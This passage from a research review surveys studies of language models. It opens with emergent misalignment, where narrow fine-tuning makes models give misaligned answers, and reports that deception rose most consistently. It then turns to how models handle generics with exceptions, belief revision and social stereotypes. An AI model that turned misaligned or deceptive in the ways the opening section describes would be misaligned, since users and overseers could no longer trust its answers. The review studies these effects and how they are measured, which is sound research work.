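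*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning did not build the bad behaviour from scratch.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes what the model learned in safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment lost more of it, which they interpreted as erosion. But a model that starts with more alignment also has more to lose, and they acknowledge that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' experiments count against erosion as the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

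On balance, a shift towards personas the model already had is the better explanation. It accounts for the breadth of the effect, the educational control and the small amount of good data needed to reverse it. But the model gives ordinary answers most of the time, so "switch" is too strong a word. The leftover insecure code suggests that the model also learned something about the task itself.

### Could the score create the jump?

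The best-known argument that sudden changes come from how behaviour is measured concerns model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these abilities appear suddenly because of the metric the researcher chooses.

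Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.6, it gets the whole answer right 0.6 percent of the time. This rises to 11 percent at a probability of 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9, and 90 percent at 0.99. The score can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply while the probability for each token improves steadily.

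Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests using the probability of the correct choice, and performance still began to rise only once the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Averaging across training runs can also hide real jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to cases where separate runs fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

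**Grokking** holds up fairly well against the objection. Accuracy is a thresholded score, but in Nanda and colleagues' experiment the loss on unseen sums, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly, as did the total size of the weights. Restricted loss starts to fall earlier because it measures the rule alone, whereas ordinary loss measures the whole network. But in the million-step run, accuracy on unseen entries may have taken hundreds of thousands of steps to rise, and that rise looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic axis.

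The apparent threshold between 25 and 75 percent bad data is at least partly a result of how misalignment was scored. Wang and colleagues' grader counts only answers that pass a cut-off for malicious or unethical content. With 5 percent bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active.

The timing of the change is harder to judge. Schreiber and Goldstein averaged scores from 0 to 10 with no cut-off, and the DeepSeek-V3.1 curve still bent sharply. But an average over sampled answers depends on probabilities, which can change sharply even when the log-odds change steadily. Their "last safe step" also depends on a test of statistical significance, so it might have been earlier with a larger sample of answers.

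Tracking the probability of fixed answers at every checkpoint would help to settle this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured this at the end of training. Its three models gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time, but fine-tuning had changed them more broadly than that rate suggests. For every model, it had made the bad answer relatively more likely in at least 49 of 50 prepared pairs of good and bad answers. The researchers had picked those pairs from one model's own output, which favours a high count, but in a smaller validation set it was still nine out of ten.

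Turner and colleagues' transition is in the direction in which the adapter moves. This is a continuous measure, so the transition can't be explained by the objection that a threshold makes gradual change look sudden. However, Rao and colleagues couldn't reproduce its link to behaviour. Their own misalignment rate is open to the objection, since an answer counts as misaligned only if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If an answer meets the coherence cutoff, a drop in its alignment score from 31 to 29 is enough to make it count as misaligned.

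The evidence for **the reversal** has the same weakness as the evidence for the dose, because a score of 0.1 percent shows only that almost no answers passed the grader's cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues more generally that a single misalignment rate hides which behaviours have changed, and reports that deception rose most consistently across the models it tested. A model could therefore return to an overall score near zero and still be more deceptive than it was before.

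## General statements such as "birds fly" and their exceptions

Most people agree that birds fly, even when someone mentions penguins. But one penguin is enough to refute "all birds fly". Linguists call "birds fly" a generic, a general statement without a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some". People accept generics despite knowing of exceptions, so a counterexample is often no reason to revise one.

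There is also no fixed share of exceptions at which a generic becomes false. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that people accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", although the two properties are about equally common among ducks. People also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do, according to *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024). A model therefore can't judge a generic just by counting the cases for and against it.

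### Conclusions that new information can cancel

In monotonic reasoning, which includes classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it follows that Tweety flies, whatever else we learn. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and can't fly, our premises contradict each other and we have to give one up, most likely "all birds fly".

In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can make us withdraw a conclusion even though we still accept the premises. Given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but still believe that birds fly, and we still expect a sparrow to fly.

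A good nonmonotonic reasoner has to keep accepting the generic "birds fly", withdraw the conclusion that a penguin can fly, and still apply the generic to sparrows. A model could do any one of these and fail at the others.

### Giving up the generic after one exception

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether models keep the generic. They used seven open-weight chat models from 2023, including Llama-2-13b, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and two datasets:

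- **Everyday generics.** About 650 generics with some 19,000 examples that fit or contradict them, taken from *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022).
- **Abstract generics.** 260 pairs such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P".

The prompt began with the question of whether "Birds fly" was true, followed by "yes" as the model's answer. Next came the statement that penguins don't fly, and then the same question again. The team used three wordings of the question and took the majority answer. In control prompts, they replaced the exception with a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an unrelated one ("Hoes can be used to cut grass").

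On both datasets, every model agreed significantly less with a generic after being given an exception. For four models, agreement with the abstract generics fell to zero. The paper's introduction says that people still accept "birds fly" after learning about penguins, whereas a classical reasoner would reject it. These definitions imply that the models responded like classical reasoners, although the abstract describes their response as in line with human nonmonotonic reasoning.

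A model that rejects an everyday generic such as "birds fly" because of an exception such as penguins revises too much. "Penguins don't fly" is compatible with "birds fly", and a model trained on a large amount of text had presumably learned about penguins before it first answered "yes" when asked whether birds fly, so the exception should barely change the log-odds of the generic.

The zeros on the abstract generics are weaker evidence of an error, even though they look worse. The models had no prior information about property P, and the prompt supplied their first "yes". Their only evidence was that eagles lack the property, which is a reasonable basis for doubting that birds have it.

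A more basic problem is that agreement also fell in the controls, which contained no counterexamples. After supporting examples, it fell significantly for every model, and Mixtral's agreement with the abstract generics fell below 10 percent. After unrelated examples, four of the seven models agreed with fewer than half of the everyday generics they had just accepted. Only OpenHermes, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned partly on computer code, stayed above 85 percent on both datasets after unrelated examples.

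The design makes such falls likely. The team kept only everyday generics that the model had initially accepted, so agreement started at 100 percent and any instability could only lower it. They also tested the generics that each model had rejected, and agreement with these rose after supporting examples, as it should, but also after exceptions and unrelated examples. The models' answers were evidently unstable in both directions, and some of the fall after exceptions must come from this instability.

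### Do models read "birds fly" as "all birds fly"?

A model that took "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly" would be right to reject it after being given penguins as a counterexample. People sometimes confuse the two in the other direction and accept a false universal statement because the generic is true, which psychologists call generic overgeneralisation. Allaway and colleagues report earlier experiments in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and on almost 20 percent of trials even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs.

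Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same error in BERT and RoBERTa. They put a blank in front of generics such as "lions have manes" and examined the words each model ranked highest to fill it. In the lion example, BERT ranked "all" first and RoBERTa ranked "some" first. But Ralethe and Buys counted "some" and "few" as overgeneralisation, along with "all" and "every". Allaway and colleagues object that judging that some ducks lay eggs is not overgeneralisation, since some do.

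The same problem affects Ralethe and Buys's remedy, which was to train the models further on facts about animals. The models then ranked quantifiers lower, and Ralethe and Buys concluded that overgeneralisation had decreased. But BERT's new first choice for the sentence about lions was "mountain", and mountain lions have no manes, so the measure can improve even when the completed sentence is false.

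Allaway and colleagues asked four models for the five best quantifiers to put before a generic, with and without an exception in the prompt. They counted only the universal words "all" and "every". Mentioning an exception made these words much less common in GPT-4's lists but more common in those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B. The test is lenient because a model can list "all" as its fifth choice without preferring it.

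In a stricter test on 1,000 generics about animals, they asked the models in separate prompts whether, for example, all birds can fly and whether penguins can't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered both questions correctly about 71 percent of the time. The reported figures imply that the models accepted both the universal statement and its exception for roughly a quarter of the generics. Not knowing the exceptions could explain the models' errors in only about 2 percent of all cases.

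Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues examined models' probabilities instead of their answers. They put "all", "most" or "some" before a generic and checked which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for the model to predict. For three Mistral models, "all" and "most" each fitted best for about 40 percent of generics, and "some" for about 18 percent. "All" is correct for generics without exceptions, such as "beetles are insects", so the models should be misreading fewer than 40 percent of generics as universal.

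A universal reading may therefore explain some of the rejections that Leidinger and colleagues found. It best fits the results for OpenHermes, which kept agreeing with abstract generics about birds and mammals after every supporting or unrelated example and stopped after an exception. A universal reading can't explain why the other models also stopped agreeing with generics after unrelated examples.

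### Or are they deferring to the user?

Someone who says that penguins don't fly and then asks again whether birds fly seems to be objecting to the first answer. A model trained to please users might change its answer for that reason alone.

Leidinger and colleagues also ran a version without the first question and answer. Agreement with the everyday generics still fell considerably after exceptions, so the repeated question can't fully explain the drop. On the abstract generics, however, agreement now fell considerably for every model except OpenHermes. Even the strongest evidence that models read generics as universal claims may therefore partly reflect the repeated question.

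Removing the first exchange doesn't rule out deference, because a user who mentions penguins before asking about birds may still seem to be hinting at "no". A better test would ask the model to name some flightless birds itself and then ask whether birds fly, so that a "no" would be hard to attribute to a user's objection. For now, general instability explains more of the results than either a universal reading or deference, since it also explains the control results.

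### Applying the rule to a new case

A model could answer "no" to "birds fly" and still expect a sparrow to fly. Allaway and colleagues tested this more directly by asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to apply a generic to an unfamiliar kind of animal. The premises might be that sheep have horns and that a Yeb, an invented kind, is a sheep. Half the questions included a real type, such as bighorn sheep, between Yeb and sheep.

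The team then added an exception unrelated to Yebs: sheep whose horns have been removed for safety don't have horns. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model agreed that each conclusion logically followed.

| Model | "A Yeb has horns", no exception | "A Yeb has horns", with exception | "A Yeb does not have horns", no exception | "A Yeb does not have horns", with exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
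| GPT-3 | 94.4 | 16.4 | 3.2 | 44.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.5 | 72.7 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The fall in the first pair of columns may not be a mistake. In strict logic, "sheep have horns" doesn't guarantee that any particular sheep has them, so a model that answers that the conclusion doesn't follow is correct. The exception may have shifted the models toward this strict reading. People also sometimes stop applying a generic to new cases after hearing about an exception.

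The last column does show a mistake by GPT-3.5, which agreed more often than not that Yebs have no horns, although the premises give no reason to think they have lost them. It extended the exception to a case the exception didn't cover, as if seeing kettle reviews labelled "negative" had led it to label praise of toasters "negative" too. GPT-4 rarely did this and mostly kept applying the generic, as a model that had stored an exception should.

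### When to withdraw a conclusion

Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep a conclusion that they should withdraw. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R for this, based on a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne introduced in 1989. It starts with two premises:

- If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
- She has an essay to finish.

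The test starts with premises that imply a woman will study late in the library, then adds one of two further premises. "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library" suggests an extra requirement, and most people switch to "she may or may not study late". "If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library" only gives another reason to go, so most people keep the original conclusion.

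The researchers used GPT-4 models to generate most of the material from a database of everyday events. Five people judged each added premise, and the team kept only questions on which at least four agreed. The final dataset has 1,074 questions where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. The overall score is the unweighted average of the accuracy on these two groups.

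The table compares some of the results, in percent, with two fixed strategies that need no understanding of the added premise. The models answered directly except where stated.

| Model or strategy | Correct when it should withdraw | Correct when it should keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the conclusion | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always answer "may or may not" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
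| Llama-3 70B | 11.0 | 92.1 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7 | 82.7 | 51.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 35.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, told to plan first | 44.0 | 53.1 | 48.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average of all the models, but it barely beat a strategy of never revising. It hardly distinguished requirements from alternatives, withdrawing its conclusion in 16.8 percent of the cases where it should have and in up to 13.3 percent of those where it shouldn't have.

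The answer key makes these scores harder to interpret. Classical logic is monotonic, so "she will study late" follows from the first two premises whatever the third one adds. The phrase "necessarily had to follow" in the question also invites a strictly logical answer. A perfect classical reasoner would score exactly 50 percent. Some models may therefore have lost points for applying classical logic rather than for missing the hint about the library, although the human judges read the same wording less strictly.

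Wilie and colleagues found that models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping them. This would be expected if a model can't tell the two kinds of premise apart. Such a model can only change how often it answers "may or may not", which raises one score and lowers the other. A model that recognised requirements could improve both scores.

Some prompts improved both scores. Planning first helped Mixtral on both, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 14.5 to 20.5 percent when it should withdraw a conclusion and from 55.2 to 65.2 percent when it should keep one. Part of these gains may come from better formatting, since the team counted badly formatted answers as errors. Averaged over the large models, such prompts raised the overall score by only about one point.

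The models in Leidinger's experiment revised too readily, while most of those in Belief-R hardly revised at all. This may be because the new information in Leidinger's experiment seemed to conflict more openly with the old. "Penguins don't fly" looks like a denial of "birds fly", although it isn't one. The sentence about the library doesn't deny anything, so a model has to work out that the library might close. But the two projects used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

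None of these experiments included a model trained to reason at length, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Step-by-step prompts made little difference to Leidinger's results, but they are a poor substitute for that training. *BeliefShift* (2026) examines the related problem of distinguishing between changes that follow from new evidence and drift caused by the model's own bias, but it concerns how well a model tracks its user's beliefs. The most relevant recent evidence is BeliefTrack's pilot, in which GPT-5.2 still made some errors when the examples contained irrelevant remarks. Newer models may well handle exceptions such as penguins correctly and still have trouble with irrelevant remarks.

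## Social stereotypes and people who do not fit them

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group of people, and like "birds fly" it can survive many exceptions. Psychologists have studied how people respond to group members who don't fit the stereotype. In their most useful experiment for this question, they kept the amount of contrary evidence the same and varied only how many people it came from.

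### Evidence spread over many people or packed into a few

Weber and Crocker (1983) gave people descriptions of members of an occupation, such as librarians or corporate lawyers, and then measured their views of the occupation as a whole. In one version, the details that contradicted the stereotype were spread over many members. In the other, the same number of such details came from a few members who contradicted it in almost every way.

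For example, suppose people expect lawyers to be well dressed, hard-working and ambitious. They read three details about each of nine lawyers, one for each trait, and nine of the 27 details contradict the stereotype. In the spread version, each lawyer has one contrary trait. In the packed version, three lawyers contradict the stereotype on all three traits and the other six fit it fully.

The three accounts of stereotype change make different predictions. Under bookkeeping, both versions should change the stereotype equally, because only the number of contrary details matters. Under conversion, the packed version should change it more, because its three very unusual lawyers are striking. Under subtyping, the packed version should change it less, because people can set those three aside as a special kind of lawyer, while nobody in the spread version stands out enough for that.

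Weber and Crocker found that stereotypes changed more when the contrary evidence was spread across many group members than when it was concentrated in a few, which supports subtyping. Contrary evidence from a larger sample also had more effect, as bookkeeping predicts, but they found little support for conversion. In later experiments, contrary members changed the stereotype more if they were otherwise typical of the group. This also fits subtyping, since someone who is unusual in several ways is easier to treat as a special case. However, the participants read short descriptions in a single session, so the results may not apply well to stereotypes that people have held for years.

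### Updating the group or starting a new one

Gershman and Cikara's 2023 paper in *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* explains these results as a form of clustering. On their account, a learner infers social groups from which traits occur together, rather than taking the groups as given. When someone doesn't fit a group's stereotype, the learner can either keep them in the group and revise the stereotype, or assign them to a new group and leave the stereotype almost unchanged.

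A simplified learner of this kind shows why packing matters. For each new person, it calculates

odds of a new cluster = (α/n) × P(traits if new cluster) / P(traits if existing group)

Here n is the number of people already in the group, and α sets how readily the learner starts new clusters. Suppose n = 20 and α = 1, and each trait fits the stereotype with probability 0.9 in the existing group and 0.5 in a new cluster, since the learner knows nothing about the new cluster yet.

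| Contrary traits out of three | Probability of these traits in the existing group | Probability in a new cluster | Probability that the person starts a new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.86 |

The learner almost certainly adds a lawyer with one contrary trait to the existing group, but probably starts a new cluster for a lawyer with three. Suppose that 18 of the original 20 lawyers, or 90 percent, were ambitious, and that nine new lawyers have nine contrary traits in total. In the spread version, each new lawyer has one contrary trait, so all nine join the group. Only six of them are ambitious, which weakens the stereotype by lowering the ambitious share to 24 out of 29, or 83 percent. In the packed version, three of the new lawyers have three contrary traits each, and the learner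 sets them aside. It adds only the six typical lawyers, which slightly strengthens the stereotype by raising the share to 24 out of 26, or 92 percent.

The belief-dynamics equation can't produce this difference, because it counts contrary examples and ignores who they describe.

### Contrary people in the prompt

Oba, Kaneko and Bollegala (2023), in *In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models*, added sentences to the prompt about people whose jobs are unusual for their gender. A typical one was "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." They tested MPT, OpenLLaMA and Llama 2, three models from 2023 with 7 billion weights each.

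They measured the effect on 262 pairs of sentences about gender from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark in which one sentence of each pair expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. One pair is "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. For each pair, they divided the stereotypical sentence's probability by the other's and took the logarithm, then averaged the results over all pairs. In their example, the probabilities change from 0.63 and 0.21 to 0.48 and 0.41, so the logarithm falls from 1.10 to 0.16, but the model still gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability.

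The contrary sentences lowered this average in all three models. They worked better than either an instruction to avoid gender stereotypes or an equal mix of stereotypical and contrary examples with an instruction to treat people equally. The side effects seemed small. Accuracy on two tests of everyday reasoning, COPA and HellaSwag, fell by 0 to 7 percent, but the team used only 100 questions from each, so a few answers could account for the whole loss.

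The best results came from three sentences or fewer, whereas the belief-dynamics equation predicts that more contrary examples should always help. But this isn't a fair test of the equation, because Oba and colleagues generated 200 sentences of each type and used the most predictable ones for the model first, so longer prompts also contained less predictable sentences.

A lower average score isn't always an improvement, because the ideal is zero and scores can fall below it. After one sentence about a female firefighter, Llama 2's score on a pair about a skilled engineer fell by 376 percent. A fall of more than 100 percent reverses the preference, and in this case the model favoured the woman more strongly than it had favoured the man. A second sentence reduced the fall to 260 percent.

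The engineer result could also come from copying. A prompt that mentions a woman makes words such as "she" more likely later, whatever her job. The comparison prompts didn't include a woman in a stereotypical job, such as "Alyssa became a nurse", which would have helped test this. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because neutral descriptions such as "Dental hygienists ensure oral health" also lowered the average, though by less. Those descriptions mention no one who contradicts a stereotype, so part of the effect didn't depend on counterexamples.

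### Fine-tuning on altered text

In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) report that ten training examples significantly reduce gender bias in BERT. They used BERT to find the passages where its predictions depended most on gender, and replaced the gendered words with phrases such as "he or she" and "either girl or boy". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited passages for 30 epochs.

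The table gives their main results for passages from Wikipedia. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 percent means no overall preference for stereotypes. The last column shows how often BERT preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one, so higher is better.

| Altered passages | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Meaningful word preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 57.3% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 54.6% | 80.3% |
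| 100 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 78.7% |

The effect is much smaller than the main claim suggests. On CrowS-Pairs, the change after ten passages amounts to seven of the 262 pairs. A second table, which seems to describe the same setting, gives an average CrowS-Pairs score of 55.6 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 points over three runs, so the improvement is no larger than the variation between runs. That table also shows no loss in the preference for meaningful words, so the size of that side effect is uncertain.

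The altered passages were also not counterexamples, because "he or she" doesn't describe a woman doing a job that the model associates with men. Mentioning the two genders together should push their probabilities towards equality without teaching the model about people who break the pattern.

Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, used much more text, about 514,000 tokens. They made two versions. Both replaced words such as "newsmen" with neutral ones such as "reporters", and one also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They fine-tuned GPT-2, Phi-1.5 (a small Microsoft model) and RoBERTa-large on each version for one epoch and for three, which gives four results per model.

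The table shows the score before fine-tuning and the range of those four results. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts stereotypical sentences and their reversed versions, and a negative score means the model favours the stereotypes. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence about a man or woman with a hurtful word.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias, gender | HONEST |
|---|---|---|---|
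| GPT-2 | 56.9% → 54.2 to 55.0% | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 | 14.0% → 10.1 to 12.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7% → 50.8 to 51.9% | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 | 7.9% → 8.4 to 12.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.2% → 49.0 to 56.3% | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 | 3.5% → 1.2 to 4.4% |

All 12 fine-tuned models improved on CrowS-Pairs, but they often did not improve on one or both of the other measures, RedditBias and HONEST. Phi-1.5 almost reached the ideal score on CrowS-Pairs but got worse on both other measures in all four settings. RoBERTa improved on all three measures in only one of its four settings, three epochs of fine-tuning on the text with neutral nouns and pronouns. Bartl and Leavy did not test whether fine-tuning damaged the models' general performance.

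The CrowS-Pairs score can improve even when a model becomes more stereotypical on some sentences, because it combines sentences that express a stereotype with sentences that contradict one. GPT-2's combined score improved after one epoch of training with neutral nouns and pronouns, although its stereotypical choices rose from 53.5 to 58.9 percent on the first kind of sentence, which is the larger set. On the second kind, they fell from 62.1 to 49.5 percent.

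### Did the stereotype change, or only the benchmark score?

If a model has really stopped associating nursing with women, the change should extend to nurses it hasn't read about and to text it writes freely. If it has revised a broader rule about gender and work, the change should also extend to other occupations. In the kettle shop example, the corresponding comparisons are new kettles and other products.

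Oba and colleagues have some evidence of an effect beyond the jobs in the prompt. Their sentences were all about jobs, while CrowS-Pairs also covers other gender stereotypes, and in one example the prompts weakened a preference about who dreams of becoming a parent. But they didn't report separate averages for the jobs in the prompt, other jobs and unrelated stereotypes. Their result also can't show a lasting change, since the sentences were only in the prompt.

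The best evidence on how fine-tuning affects free text is the HONEST score, which improved in GPT-2 and got worse in Phi-1.5. The effect on other groups was also mixed. On the RedditBias test about gay and queer people, fine-tuning improved GPT-2's score and worsened Phi-1.5's in every setting. Thakur and colleagues claim only to have reduced the models' scores on a set of measures, not gender bias in general.

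Other research suggests that sentence probabilities are an informative but incomplete measure of stereotyping. In *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024) compared models' sentence probabilities with the character profiles the models wrote, covering 40 combinations of gender and ethnicity. Both measures linked the same groups to the same stereotypes. Larger models wrote more stereotypical profiles, even when told to avoid stereotypes. However, the agreement between the two measures doesn't show that an intervention would lower both.

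Bai et al. (2025) tested eight models that appeared unbiased on standard benchmarks and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The interventions described above changed some model answers, but there is little evidence that they removed the underlying stereotypes.

### What newer models write

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in about 650,000 short stories that 23 recent models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a job or religion, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model invented the rest. Other language models then extracted the character's age, gender, income and further attributes from the story.

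The team counted an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Lift is an attribute's share among characters with the fixed fact divided by its share among all characters. If 40 percent of all characters are women, for example, women must make up at least 80 percent of the characters with a given job. If more than half of all characters are women, no job can reach a lift of 2 for women, so this rule can exclude strong stereotypes about common attributes.

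The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. The raters judged between 20 and 45 of each model's associations harmful. In all 23 models, non-binary characters were disproportionately likely to work in the arts, and 12 models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Characters in administrative support jobs were disproportionately women in all ten languages. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had scored 99.7 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias.

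Larger and more capable models didn't produce fewer harmful associations. Telling a model to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced these associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters didn't do noticeably better than a neutral prompt. None of these prompts included people who didn't fit the stereotypes, so the results don't show how the models respond to counterexamples.

Two further results suggest that corrections may not extend to other languages or social groups. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two languages, so a test or intervention in English could miss many of them. The models also rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than the human raters did, but underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, income and education. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research.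 This would be consistent with corrections mostly affecting the groups developers have worked on, although a different panel of raters might have disagreed with the models about other groups.

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested stereotypes on tasks where there was little to learn from existing text. They showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what came to mind. Other participants predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or introverts, would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B, both old by late 2026, did the same tasks.

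The researchers had the two models guess which of two groups each set of answers came from, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The models were right 46 to 60 percent of the time for people's own answers, so the real groups hardly differed. Accuracy was 57 to 79 percent for people's predictions about groups and 71 to nearly 100 percent for the models' predictions. The models' stereotypes were therefore more distinct than people's, though using the same models as judges may have exaggerated the difference.

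According to the paper's abstract, the stereotypes persisted after fine-tuning on real participants' answers, but in the experiment behind this claim, the researchers instead put one person's answers to three images in GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked it to predict that person's answer to a fourth. The model's predictions varied less between people than the real answers did, but they also barely differed between groups. This shows that the model didn't capture individual differences well, but not whether information about real people would weaken its stereotypes when it makes predictions about groups.

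### New stereotypes from a model's own choices

A model can also generalise about a group and then make choices that keep it from seeing evidence that would correct the generalisation. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 jobs in a fictional city. In each round, the model chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. The model was not told that every applicant had a 90 percent chance of success at every job.

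Suppose the model hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, and goes on hiring Tufas as doctors. Nine times out of ten, the new doctor also succeeds. Wekis would have done equally well, but the model gets no evidence of this because it doesn't hire any as doctors. It is right that Tufas are good doctors, but it never sees a counterexample to its false belief that they are better than the others.

The team measured how unevenly each group was distributed across four job types. Their index is 0 if a group's jobs are spread evenly, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 2 if they are all of one type. Random hiring scores 0.25 because chance leaves some imbalance among only 40 hires. People scored 0.84, and the newest models tested averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4, answering without reasoning first, scored 1.79.

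In most cases, the groups got different jobs in different runs, so early results rather than the invented names seem to have shaped the pattern. But Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning made much more consistent assignments across runs than the other models did, which suggests that the names or the order of the applicants also influenced its choices.

It is less clear that the models formed stereotypes in the usual sense. When everyone succeeds 90 percent of the time, a model loses nothing by always hiring the same group for a job. The index measures whom a model hired, and a model could hire that way without estimating that the other groups were worse. People in the original experiment also rated the groups differently afterwards, which is better evidence of a stereotype.

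When the team lowered the success rate to 10 percent, most hires failed, which gave the model a reason to try someone else. The groups' jobs then became more evenly distributed, and GPT-4o without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning even scored below the random baseline. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, had little effect.

The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired someone from the same group for the same type of job. This encouraged the model to keep trying other groups. With the bonus, almost all the models except Gemini scored below the random baseline. Asking the models to be fair helped less. Wu and colleagues note that enforcing variety could reduce the number of successful hires if success rates actually differed between groups.

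### A spread-or-packed test for language models

None of these studies repeated Weber and Crocker's comparison on a language model. The hiring game can't make that comparison in its current form because each applicant appears only once, with a single result. A direct test would need several facts about each person.

Researchers could start with an invented profession, so that the model has no stereotype of it from pretraining, and describe 20 members who mostly fit a pattern. They would then add the nine people from the lawyer example. Both versions of the prompt would contain the same 27 facts in the same order and differ only in which name is attached to each fact. The researchers would repeat this with many random orders, because recent examples can have more influence, and record the probability the model assigns to each trait for a new member of the profession.

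If the model adjusts the stereotype a little for each contrary fact, as in bookkeeping, it should give about the same probability in both versions. If it forms subtypes, the stereotype should remain stronger in the packed version, as in the worked example (92 percent versus 83 percent). If three very unusual people trigger a conversion, a sudden large change in the stereotype, then the stereotype should be weaker in the packed version.

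An equal result could also mean that the model failed to track who did what. The researchers would therefore also need to ask about the named people, and leave out models that couldn't match the facts to the names.

Researchers could also give the three unusual people a shared trait, such as having attended the same college, and ask the model about a new person from that college. A model that had formed a subtype should predict that this person is unusual too, while still applying the stereotype to everyone else. Fine-tuning on the same descriptions, with several rewordings of each, would show whether the model's weights store exceptions to the stereotype in the same way.
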